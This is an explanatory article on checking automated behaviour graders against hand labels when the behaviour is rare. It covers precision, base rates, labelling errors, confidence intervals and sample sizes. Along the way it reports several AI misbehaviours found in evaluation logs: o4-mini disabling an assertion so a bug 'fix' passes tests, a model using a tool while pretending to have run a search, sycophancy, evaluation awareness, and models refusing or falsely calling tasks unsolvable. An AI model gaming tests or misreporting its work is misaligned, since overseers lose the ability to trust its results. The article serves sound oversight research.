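# Validating a Behaviour Grader Against Hand Labels When the Behaviour Is Rare

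## What a behaviour grader does and why rare behaviours make it hard to check

A behaviour grader is an automatic judge that reads records of what an AI system did and marks whether each one shows a particular behaviour. Most graders are language models given a prompt that describes what to look for. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups use them to find conduct such as cheating on a test or flattering a user, and to estimate how often it occurs. To validate a grader, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people who have read the same records. The comparison is easy to interpret when the behaviour is common, but when at most one record in a hundred shows it, a grader can agree with people on almost every record and still miss most instances of the behaviour.

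### What a grader reads and returns

Researchers call the record a transcript or a log. For a chatbot, it is the conversation. An agent is a model that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Its transcript also includes the task instructions, each tool call and its result, and often the reasoning the model wrote before acting. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scanner" for any automated method of detecting patterns in such logs. Scanners include plain text searches and language models; a language model used this way is also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder".

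Their worked example shows what the language model adds. They suspected that models were refusing parts of a cybersecurity benchmark, and began by searching the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading by hand showed that models worded their refusals in many ways, sometimes without an obvious keyword. So the team wrote a prompt asking a language model to read each whole transcript and sort it into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt at the task to a persistent refusal. Reading the whole transcript mattered because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

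A grader can output a yes or no, a category as in the refusal example, a count, a rating on a scale such as 0 to 5, or a probability. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the same prompt and asked each to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that a transcript showed reward hacking, which is behaviour that satisfies a test without doing the task behind it. With the threshold set at 50, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the clean transcripts and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. Part of the gap comes from the choice of threshold, since GPT-5 Nano's scores ran high even for benign transcripts. With a higher threshold, the models would flag fewer clean transcripts but miss more real cases. Once the researcher fixes the threshold, each score becomes a yes or no, and the grader can be checked like any other yes/no grader.

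### Why researchers use graders, and on what

The main reason for using a grader is the volume of text. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a single agent run can extend over thousands of actions and millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs many such evaluations, describes manual review as prohibitively time-consuming and warns that spot checks may miss something as infrequent as cheating. Pass rates cannot replace reading transcripts, because an agent can pass a task in a way the task's designers never intended. The UK AI Security Institute now increasingly supplements its pass rates with transcript analysis, according to Wynne and Ududec (2025) in *Assuring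 agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

Developers have even more conversations to review. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used graders built on OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model to study about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person more than twenty years of full-time work.

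Reward hacking is one of the behaviours researchers most often grade this way. CAISI searched its own logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. In one task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (a check that stops the program when something is wrong). It disabled the assertion and submitted that as its fix. CAISI found that o4-mini passed tests by such means in 5 of 498 tasks (1%), and that OpenAI's o3 read a newer, already fixed version of the code in 2 of 498. Human reviewers confirmed each case, but CAISI says its tool may have missed others.

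Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is another common target; Dubois and colleagues list excessive agreement and insincere praise among its signs. A third is evaluation awareness, where a model remarks in its reasoning that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did this in 26.8% of transcripts from a suite of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. In deployment, a grader that did well on the test suite would be applied to transcripts in which the behaviour is more than a thousand times rarer.

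Low rates are normal in deployment. Williams and colleagues tracked twenty categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The most frequent, fabricated facts, came to 322 per 100,000 assistant turns, or about a third of one per cent. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, came to 35 per 100,000. These figures come from graders that OpenAI had validated but describes as possibly imperfect, so how far to trust them depends on how well the graders were checked.

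### The two-by-two table

Checking a grader begins with counting four outcomes. Each transcript has two verdicts, the grader's and a human reader's. The human verdict is called the hand label and serves as the reference. A transcript that truly shows the behaviour is a positive, and one that does not is a negative. The grader flags a transcript when it returns "yes".

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are positives. Assume for now that the hand labels contain no mistakes. The grader flags 80% of the positives and 2% of the negatives.

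| | Grader flags | Grader does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand label: behaviour present | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Hand label: behaviour absent | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 (correct negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all transcripts that are positives: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
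- Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of positives that the grader flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of negatives that the grader leaves unflagged: 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%.
- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are positives: 80 out of 278, or 29%.

Seven of every ten flags are wrong, even though the grader is right about 98% of negatives and 80% of positives. This happens because there are 99 negatives for every positive, so an error rate of only 2% among the negatives produces 198 false alarms, more than twice the number of hits. Anyone who treated every flag as correct would also estimate the behaviour's frequency at 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate.

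Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single row of the table, so adding more negatives to the pile leaves both unchanged in expectation. Precision mixes the two rows and moves with the base rate:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

With the same grader and a base rate of 50%, precision would be 98%, so a result on a balanced test set can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Quan and colleagues used data with roughly as many hacking transcripts as clean ones, where a false-alarm rate of 2.2% looks negligible. At the same rate, 10,000 transcripts with 100 positives would produce about 218 false alarms. Even if the detector caught every positive, fewer than one in three flags would be correct.

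The formula simplifies by treating sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the grader. Neither depends on the base rate, but both depend on how difficult the transcripts are. Among the detectors that Quan and colleagues tested on all their sources, the four strongest had sensitivities 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two collections of multi-turn, tool-using transcripts than on the other material. Those collections differ from the rest in several ways at once, so the comparison does not show what caused the drop. Still, a sensitivity estimate describes the particular set of positives it was measured on, and the grader's sensitivity may differ on another set.

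### A grader that always returns "no"

The simplest summary of the table is raw agreement, the share of transcripts on which the grader and the human give the same verdict. In the example, they agree on the 80 hits and the 9,702 correct negatives, or 9,782 of 10,000 transcripts (97.8%). Most readers would consider that an excellent result.

A single line of code that returns "no" for every transcript would be wrong about the 100 positives and right about all 9,900 negatives, so it would agree with the human on 99.0% of transcripts. By raw agreement, it would be a better grader than the language model, although it would never detect the behaviour.

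The real grader makes 218 mistakes (20 misses and 198 false alarms), while the line of code that always answers "no" makes 100. Compared with that rule, the real grader gets 80 more verdicts right by catching real cases, but 198 more wrong through false alarms. A grader beats the always-"no" rule on raw agreement only when its hits outnumber its false alarms, meaning that its precision exceeds one half. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity does so only when the base rate is above about 2.4%.

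| Base rate | Precision | Grader's raw agreement | Always-"no" raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.6% | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 81.6% | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 28.8% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

As the behaviour gets rarer, the grader's agreement with the human rises from 89% to 98%, but its flags go from almost always right to almost always wrong.

Researchers who use raw agreement to improve a grader can make it worse. Suppose someone rewrites the prompt to be stricter, and the new version flags only 20% of positives and 0.1% of negatives. On the same 10,000 transcripts, it makes about 10 false alarms and 80 misses, so its agreement rises to 99.1%, higher than that of both the original grader and the line of code. A team tuning for agreement would adopt this version even though it misses four in five positives.

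Similarly, a low flag rate can make a grader look better than it is. If a grader flags 35 turns in 100,000, it has raised at most 35 false alarms, so we know without hand labels that its specificity is at least about 99.96%. But we can't infer its sensitivity from the flag rate, because those 35 flags could include nearly all of the true cases or only a tenth of them.

Something close to an always-"no" grader has run in a live product. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-and-drink ordering agent built by their own company, Lumivate. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate failed none, while human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few hard-coded checks, and did not use the output of the language model that judged quality. In a corpus of 220 conversations, that model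 noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes made the gate fail a conversation. The defects were not rare, so human review exposed the problem quickly. If they had appeared in one conversation in a hundred, the same gate would have agreed with the reviewers 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also observe that studies of language-model judges almost always report agreement with human ratings but seldom report the share of real defects caught.

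### Why the misses are the hard part

A researcher can find the grader's false alarms by reading the transcripts it flagged. In the running example there are 278 of these, perhaps a few days' work. The misses are harder to find because they are among the 9,722 transcripts the grader did not flag, where only one in 486 is a miss. Kirgis and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. They argue that this event is so rare that people can easily sort true detections from false ones by hand, so the evaluator should design the procedure to keep the risk of false negatives low.

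CAISI took a similar approach when it developed its own tool. It first instructed reviewer models to flag too much, for example any use of internet search, and then reduced the false alarms. This produces fewer misses in the unflagged transcripts, which nobody reads, in exchange for more false alarms in the flagged ones, which somebody checks. The number of remaining misses is still unknown, so a behaviour reported in 1% of transcripts could have occurred in 2% or 5%.

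Validation starts with a definition of the behaviour that different people can apply consistently, and with hand labels based on that definition. The researcher then samples transcripts so that the sample includes positives, weights the results back to the population, and builds test cases with known answers. Next, the researcher calculates statistics, including chance-corrected agreement, and finally corrects the rate that the grader produced.

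## Defining the behaviour and labelling transcripts by hand

Researchers score a grader against hand labels, so a vague definition or a labelling mistake can change the score even when the grader's verdicts stay the same. Labelling mistakes matter much more when the behaviour is rare, because even a few can outnumber the real cases.

### Choosing what each label applies to

A label can apply to a single message, a turn (here, one reply by the model) or a whole transcript, and the choice changes the base rate. Williams and colleagues counted calculator hacking in 35 of every 100,000 assistant turns. If every conversation had ten assistant turns and no conversation contained the behaviour more than once, it would appear in 350 of every 100,000 conversations.

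Whether to label whole transcripts or shorter units often depends on the kind of evidence needed. As Dubois and colleagues point out, a single tool call is enough to identify a timeout, but finding an inconsistency may require the full conversation. Shorter units are also easier for language models, which tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. A practical compromise is to label whole transcripts and have each labeller note the messages that justify a "yes". Comparing the notes will show when two people gave the same label for different reasons.

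Labelling a long text also requires a rule for combining judgements of its parts into one label. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Several of its questions ask whether the reply does something "at any point", so one sentence is enough for a "yes". *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a sycophancy grader built at Meta. When a user makes several claims in one message, the grader assesses the reply to each claim and gives the whole reply the worst of those results.

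Labellers and grader should also see the same material. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reader needs the full task instructions to judge whether an agent cheated. The reader may also need the intended solution. If only the human labeller has the solution, some disagreements will come from the grader's missing information rather than its judgement.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric is the written procedure for deciding whether the behaviour is present. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, reading example transcripts to find what might confuse a labeller, and gradually turning the question into necessary and sufficient conditions. The conditions should be things a reader can observe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) contrasts "high quality", which leaves the standard to each rater, with a rule that passes work if it includes every requested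 behaviour, violates no stated constraint and makes no factual claim without support in the record.

She also asks for exclusions, counterexamples and boundary cases, especially cases on which experts first disagreed. For reward hacking in coding tasks, such as o4-mini's disabled assertion, part of a rubric might look like this:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Include | The agent disables or edits a check so that its submission passes, and the original fault remains |
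| Exclude | The agent considers this shortcut in its reasoning but submits a real fix |
| Exclude | The task instructions tell the agent to change the check |
| Borderline: counts | The agent disables a check while debugging and forgets to restore it before submitting |
| Borderline: does not count | The agent disables the check but tells the user plainly that the fault remains |

Another team could reasonably decide the borderline cases the other way. For validation, it matters more that the labellers and the grader apply the same decision.

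Exclusions matter most when the behaviour resembles something harmless and much more common. A rubric that equated sycophancy with agreement would count every reply that confirms a correct statement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore combine judgements of whether the user's claim deserves agreement and how far the model challenged or endorsed it. Supportive language alone does not count as sycophancy, but a reply can count without expressing agreement, for example if the model drafts a document that exaggerates the user's qualifications.

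Reese and colleagues' results suggest how much the wording can matter. They used seven yes/no questions and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Their best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human consensus perfectly (1.00) on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help. A majority vote of three judges reached only 0.34 on whether the reply encouraged or embellished the user's delusion. The researchers suspect that embellishment is harder to tie to specific signs in the text.

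Before the main study, they had tried the questions on three practice cases and reworded the ones with poor agreement between raters. Jarmak recommends repeating this cycle with fresh items each time, because people who have just discussed a set of transcripts will agree on them even if the new wording is no clearer. She cites a project by Cemri and colleagues in which six annotators repeated the cycle until their kappa reached 0.88, and only then tested an automatic annotator.

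Dubois and colleagues advise putting every change that affects what counts as the behaviour into the rubric. If a developer adds a new exclusion only to the grader's prompt, the grader and the labellers will use different definitions.

### Handling "possible" cases

Some transcripts will remain unclear under any rubric. If labellers must answer yes or no, two people who read such a transcript the same way may choose different answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates this effect from lapses of attention and from real differences of interpretation. All three look the same in a table of yes/no labels.

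They propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes/no question, adding "maybe" achieves the same thing if raters always choose it when both answers are reasonable. The answer format can affect which grader a team selects. In a toxicity-rating test with five commercial language models, the grader chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for ambiguity.

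When a behaviour is rare, there may be as many possible cases as clear ones. Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain 100 clear positives and another 100 possible cases. The base rate is 1% under a narrow definition that counts only the clear positives, and 2% under a broad one that counts both. If the grader flags 80 of the clear positives and 30 of the possible cases, its sensitivity is 80% under the narrow definition and 55% under the broad one. The researcher should choose the main definition before seeing the grader's results, and also report the figure for the other definition.

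Dropping the unclear cases would usually make the grader look more accurate than it is. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' validation, the grader matched the human majority on 93% of items where all three annotators agreed and on 79% of those where they split two to one. Labellers also need a separate code for transcripts they cannot judge because something is missing, such as the rest of a truncated tool result, since more discussion will not resolve those cases.

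### Labelling separately and without the grader's verdict

Dubois and colleagues consider one careful annotator enough for an objective feature but want several for a subjective one. Two people should label the same transcripts independently and in random order, then adjudicate the disputed cases by settling them together or passing them to a third person. Reese and colleagues' two raters each made 448 judgements alone, then reviewed their disagreements together to reach a consensus. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three annotators also discussed conflicting cases, but each could keep their own label if unconvinced, and the majority label became the reference.

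Jarmak recommends storing each rater's original label, the adjudicated label and the version of the rubric in use. If the file holds only final labels, nobody can tell which decisions were difficult. It also helps to record a short reason for each decision. Then, if ten disputes involve the same clause, the team can rewrite the clause and find every label that depended on it.

Dubois and colleagues also advise keeping raters blind to the grader's output and to the result the researcher expects. A grader's explanation usually comes with a confident verdict and a few quotations chosen to support it, so a reviewer who reads it first may check whether the argument is plausible instead of judging the transcript.

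Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this kind of influence in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They gave subjective labelling tasks to 410 crowdworkers, some of whom saw suggestions from a language model, and collected more than 7,000 labels. The suggestions did not make people faster, but people often adopted them. This changed the distribution of labels, and language models scored significantly better against the assisted labels than against labels made without help. Experts reading agent transcripts may be more or less suggestible than crowdworkers, so the effect may differ in size for them.

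Even moderate deference to the grader would distort a validation. The grader in the running example flags 278 of 10,000 transcripts, and 80 of those flags are correct. If reviewers who see its reasoning accept one in five of its 198 false alarms along with the 80 correct flags, they will confirm about 120 flags. The grader's precision will then appear to be 43% when it is 29%.

Showing labellers the grader's reasoning can help them notice things they would otherwise miss. *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a language model. Similarly, in a transcript of several hundred messages, a pointer to message 212 may reveal something that a careful reader missed. To keep this benefit, the team can have labellers record a blind verdict first, then show them the passages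 the grader cited and record any change separately. The team can then use the blind labels to measure agreement and the revised ones to help correct the reference.

Labellers also should not know why a transcript was selected. Someone who knows that a batch contains only flagged transcripts already knows how the grader classified each one.

### How small labelling errors grow

Suppose a careful labeller correctly labels 90% of positives and 99% of negatives. In 10,000 transcripts with 100 positives, this labeller would correctly mark 90 transcripts as positive and mistakenly mark 99 of the 9,900 negatives as positive. Of the 189 positive labels, 99 (52%) would be false.

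A perfect grader would flag the 100 real positives. Only 90 of these are among the 189 positives the labeller marked, so the grader's sensitivity would appear to be 48%. The grader in the running example has a true sensitivity of 80%, but it would appear to be only 39% if the grader's mistakes were unrelated to the labeller's.

For a perfect grader, apparent sensitivity is the same as the labeller's precision, so it falls with the base rate:

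| Base rate | Share of positive labels that are false | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 1% | 52% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |

If the grader and the labeller tend to make the same mistakes, the grader's score rises. A grader that copied all the labeller's errors would get a perfect score, higher than that of a grader that made no errors.

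The usual remedy is to reread every transcript the labeller marked positive and every transcript on which the labeller and grader disagree. In the example, these are the 189 human positives and about 204 transcripts that only the grader flagged, or about 393 in all. If the second reader makes no mistakes, this removes all 99 false positives and recovers 8 of the 10 positives the labeller missed. The grader's measured sensitivity becomes 80 out of 98, or 82%, which is close to the true figure.

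The remaining error makes the grader look better than it is, because nobody rereads the transcripts that both the labeller and the grader passed over. The example assumed that their misses were unrelated, but both are likely to overlook subtle cases. If all 10 positives that the labeller missed were also among the grader's 20 misses, the second look would recover none of them, and the grader would appear to catch 80 of 90 positives, or 89%.

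Some teams save effort by rereading only the disagreements. This leaves shared false positives and shared misses uncorrected, and it can only raise agreement, because corrections can remove disagreements but not create them. To look for shared misses, the second reader also needs a random sample of transcripts that nobody marked. Mixing these with the disputed transcripts and hiding the earlier verdicts keeps the second reader from guessing which answer would count as a correction.

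With a second independent labeller, a team can find human errors without relying on the grader. If two labellers with these error rates make unrelated mistakes, together they mark 99 of the 100 positives and wrongly mark 197 negatives, so the adjudicator has 296 transcripts to read. The second labeller has to read another 10,000 transcripts, which few teams can manage for a whole population but many can for a labelled sample.

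### Why people miss rare cases

These calculations treat the labeller's 90% sensitivity as fixed, but experiments on visual search suggest that it may fall as positives become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

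Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous response, which suggests that they had pressed "no" out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that many misses remained with more demanding images, even when people could correct themselves.

In a study published in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

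None of these experiments involved transcripts. A labeller can take their time, reread, and may have to quote evidence, so they are unlikely to make errors by pressing a key too quickly. But skimming the four-hundredth clean agent log for one suspicious command is close to visual search, and the radiologists were also experts doing untimed work. A labeller who found 90% of positives in a balanced training set may therefore not find 90% when only one transcript in a hundred is positive. A team can check by adding some transcripts with known answers to the normal pile and counting how many positives the labeller catches. Shorter sessions and a required note on each "no" may also help, though they make labelling more expensive.

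### Using human agreement as context for the grader's score

If two people applying the same rubric often disagree, a grader is unlikely to match either of them closely, so researchers report human–human agreement alongside the grader's score. When the behaviour is rare, raw agreement is as misleading for labellers as it is for a grader. The two labellers in the example above would give the same verdict on 97.9% of transcripts, yet each would confirm only 43% of the other's positives. The share of positives confirmed is therefore more useful to report than raw agreement.

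Reese and colleagues' raters reached a kappa of 0.80 with each other, and Gemini reached 0.75 against their consensus. These figures aren't directly comparable. Whenever the raters disagreed, the consensus matched one of them, so on average each rater agreed with the consensus more often than with the other rater. A fairer comparison would score Gemini against each rater's original labels. Neither rater had clinical training, so their agreement shows that they applied the questions consistently, but not whether clinicians would have given the same answers.

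Agreement figures also depend on whether they are calculated before or after annotators discuss their labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report kappas of 0.81 to 0.94 between pairs of annotators, and 0.84 between the grader and the majority label. They warn that the annotators finalised their labels after discussion, so the kappas between them do not measure independent agreement. Even after discussion, one annotator found inappropriate agreement in 139 of the 299 items and another in 110.

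The grader flagged 155 items, more than any annotator did. These were the 131 that the majority had marked positive and 24 others. If the behaviour were rare, the same false positive rate would produce far more false positives than true positives.

### Keeping development and test labels apart

Researchers use hand labels both to improve the grader and to measure it, and they need a separate set for each because a grader can't be measured fairly on the labels used to improve it. They use the development labels to revise the prompt, its examples and the threshold. They use the test labels only once, after freezing the grader.

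Dubois and colleagues labelled a validation set, on which their refusal scanner reached 99.0% accuracy across its four categories. While reviewing the results, they noticed that some models abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and checked the scanner against the same validation set again. This was a sensible way to improve the scanner, but it turned the validation set into development data. Changing the definition can also change which labels are correct, so labellers need to recheck any earlier label that the new wording might affect.

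Reusing a labelled set to compare prompts is more tempting and more misleading when the set has few positives. Suppose a team tries twenty prompts on a set with 20 positives, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the prompts' errors are independent, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least one prompt catches 19 or more positives and so appears to have a sensitivity of at least 95%. Versions of the same prompt tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the best prompt's measured sensitivity would still be too high on average.

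In another part of their validation, Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the prompt examples separate from the test items. They put 27 of 126 expert-labelled items into the grader's prompt as examples and reserved the other 99 for testing. The grader matched the experts on 92.9% of the test items.

Jarmak warns that a random split can still leak answers if related items fall on both sides. Ten attempts by one agent at the same coding task may all contain the same exploit, in which case tuning a prompt on five of them effectively tunes it on the other five too. The split should keep all transcripts from the same task on one side. This constraint is most limiting when positives are scarce, because a behaviour that appears in only four tasks can provide at most four independent groups.

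Before tuning the grader, the team should decide how to divide the positives between the development and test sets. If there are 40 positives and half go to the test set, each miss lowers the measured sensitivity by five percentage points. Putting more positives in the test set makes this figure less coarse but leaves fewer for development. If the team revises the prompt because the grader did badly on the test set, those labels become development labels, and the new version needs a fresh test set.

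## Why a uniform random sample finds too few positives

A team has to find 40 positives before it can divide them between development and test. The simplest way is to label a uniform random sample, in which every transcript has the same chance of selection. This works well for a common behaviour, but at a base rate of 1%, a few hundred labels usually yield too few positives to measure the grader's sensitivity.

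### What 200 random transcripts contain

Suppose 200 transcripts are drawn at random from a large population with a 1% base rate. The expected number of positives is 200 × 0.01 = 2, but the actual number varies between samples. Each transcript has a 99% chance of being negative, so the chance that all 200 are negative is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. The chance of exactly one positive is 200 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹, or 27%. About 40% of samples therefore contain at most one positive, and only about 5% contain five or more.

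With two positives, the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The grader in the running example, which catches 80% of positives, would catch both 64% of the time, so its most likely result is 100%. Jarmak gives a similar example where 20 of every 1,000 items are defects. A random sample of 100 items then contains about two defects, and missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

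The 198 or so negatives in the sample add nothing to the estimate of sensitivity (recall). Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the sample size for recall is the number of texts that humans labelled positive. A grader "validated on 200 hand-labelled transcripts" may have been tested on only two positives, so a validation report should always give the number of positives.

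### Confidence intervals with few positives

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance variation in which items were sampled. If a researcher repeated the sampling many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. Statisticians call the percentage that actually contain it the interval's coverage.

The textbook formula, known as the Wald interval, is

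share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n)

For sensitivity, the share is the fraction of positives that the grader flagged, and n is the number of positives. The formula assumes that measured shares follow a bell curve around the true value, and it estimates the width of that curve from the measured share. Both the assumption and the estimate can be badly wrong when n is small. If the grader catches 2 of 2, the expression under the root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, although two cases can't prove the grader perfect. If it catches 8 of 10, the interval runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems when they applied the formula to language models' scores on a benchmark of 20 tool-use questions.

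A larger sample does not always fix the problem. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports confidence interval coverage for a true rate of 0.5%, a plausible base rate for a rare behaviour. Coverage was 94.5% at 591 observations but 79.2% at 592. It falls because about 15% of samples contain exactly one positive, and at 592 observations the interval from such a sample ends just below 0.5%, so it misses the true rate.

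Two other intervals work much better. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but recalculates its width for each possible true value, and includes the values that are compatible with the result. With z = 1.96, its formula is

centre = (hits + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z × √(n × share × (1 − share) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

Because z² is close to 4, the centre is roughly the share of hits after adding two imaginary hits and two misses. For 8 hits out of 10, the centre is 72% and the half-width is 23 percentage points.

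The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. Its lower limit is the sensitivity at which the grader would have a 2.5% chance of catching at least as many positives as it did, and its upper limit is the sensitivity at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching no more than it did. If the grader catches 2 of 2, the lower limit is the square root of 0.025, or about 16%. The upper limit is 100%, because a perfect grader would also catch both.

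| Positives flagged | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% to 100% | 34% to 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |

A grader that finds both positives in a sample containing only two could still miss most positives overall. Finding eight out of ten is too few to tell whether the grader misses half of all positives or one in ten. With 100 positives, the choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals hardly matters.

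With very few positives, the choice of interval method does matter, so the researcher should name the method. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary, and Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson, or a similar Bayesian interval, for samples of 40 or fewer. Clopper–Pearson, however, guarantees at least 95% coverage. A grader with a sensitivity of 30% would catch both of two positives 9% of the time, yet the Wilson interval for 2 of 2 excludes 30%. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the more cautious choice when a team wants to claim that its grader misses few positives.

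The bootstrap, which resamples the data by computer, does not solve the shortage of positives. If the grader caught both positives, every resample that contains a positive will also give 100% recall. Anglin found that the basic bootstrap, like the Wald interval, often had coverage well below 95% in small samples with high scores. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling largely fixed the low coverage.

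### How many labels to plan for

For a uniform sample, the planning rule is

labels needed = positives wanted / base rate

Finding 100 positives requires about 1,000 labels at a base rate of 10%, 10,000 at 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%. At two minutes per transcript, 10,000 labels take about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Long agent transcripts would take far longer.

The number of positives wanted depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a formula from medical testing:

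labels needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (margin² × base rate)

The sensitivity in the formula is the researcher's guess before the study. For a grader expected to catch 80% of positives, a margin of ten percentage points either way requires 62 positives, or about 6,200 labels at a base rate of 1%. A margin of five points requires about four times as many, 246 positives and about 24,600 labels. The formula uses the same approximation as the Wald interval, but the error is small at these sample sizes. Anglin gets 61 and 245 positives with a more reliable interval.

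Medical researchers face the same problem with conditions that are much more common. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives an example of evaluating a test for an inherited enzyme deficiency that requires 158 people with the deficiency. That means testing 1,580 people where the prevalence is 10%, and would mean testing 15,800 where it is 1%. Researchers often skip this calculation. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey of 40 diagnostic accuracy studies in leading eye journals, of which only one reported calculating its sample size in advance.

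The planning rule also gives only an average. At a 1% base rate, almost half of all 1,000-label samples contain fewer than the expected ten positives. A team that wants a 90% chance of at least ten needs about 1,400 labels. It should plan for more if the base rate is a guess, because a true rate of 0.5% would halve the expected number of positives.

### Repeated runs of the same task

So far, each transcript has counted as a separate piece of evidence. But runs of the same task provide less evidence than the same number of runs of different tasks, because they may all contain the same exploit, and a grader that recognises it once will probably recognise it each time.

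This affects how many positives a team finds if it samples whole tasks. In an extreme case, the behaviour occurs in every run of 1% of tasks and nowhere else. A team picks 20 tasks at random and labels ten runs of each, for a total of 200 transcripts. The expected number of positives is still two, but the chance of finding none is now 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Otherwise, the team finds at least ten positives, usually all from one task.

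Drawing individual transcripts from the whole population avoids this, and the usual intervals then apply to that population. Those intervals are too narrow if the researcher also wants the sensitivity estimate to hold for new tasks, because ten positives from one task are weak evidence about another.

Anglin studies the same problem for texts written by the same person, and her method carries over to runs of the same task. It starts with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the share of the variation in the grader's hits and misses that comes from differences between tasks. If each task contributes B positives, the effective number of positives is roughly

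n / (1 + ρ × (B − 1))

Suppose a team has 100 positives, ten from each of ten tasks, and the grader catches 80. If ρ is 0, they count as 100 independent positives. If ρ is 1, the grader catches either all or none of each task's positives, so the 100 count as only ten. If ρ is 0.3, they count as about 27, and the Wilson interval widens from 71%–87% to 62%–91%. Anglin recommends a further correction for the small number of groups, which reduces the effective number to about 20 and widens the interval to 59%–92%.

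In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, adjusting the effective number alone gave 93.0% coverage, and adding the second correction raised it to 94.7%. Bowyer and colleagues had earlier found that clustered standard errors, the usual fix for the textbook interval, still gave too little coverage in small samples, and that a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly did better.

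Both approaches require some idea of ρ, which a team can't estimate well from a handful of positives. It is safer to calculate the interval for several values of ρ and to report how many tasks the positives came from. When a team can choose, it usually learns more by labelling one run from each of many tasks than many runs from a few.

### The rule of three

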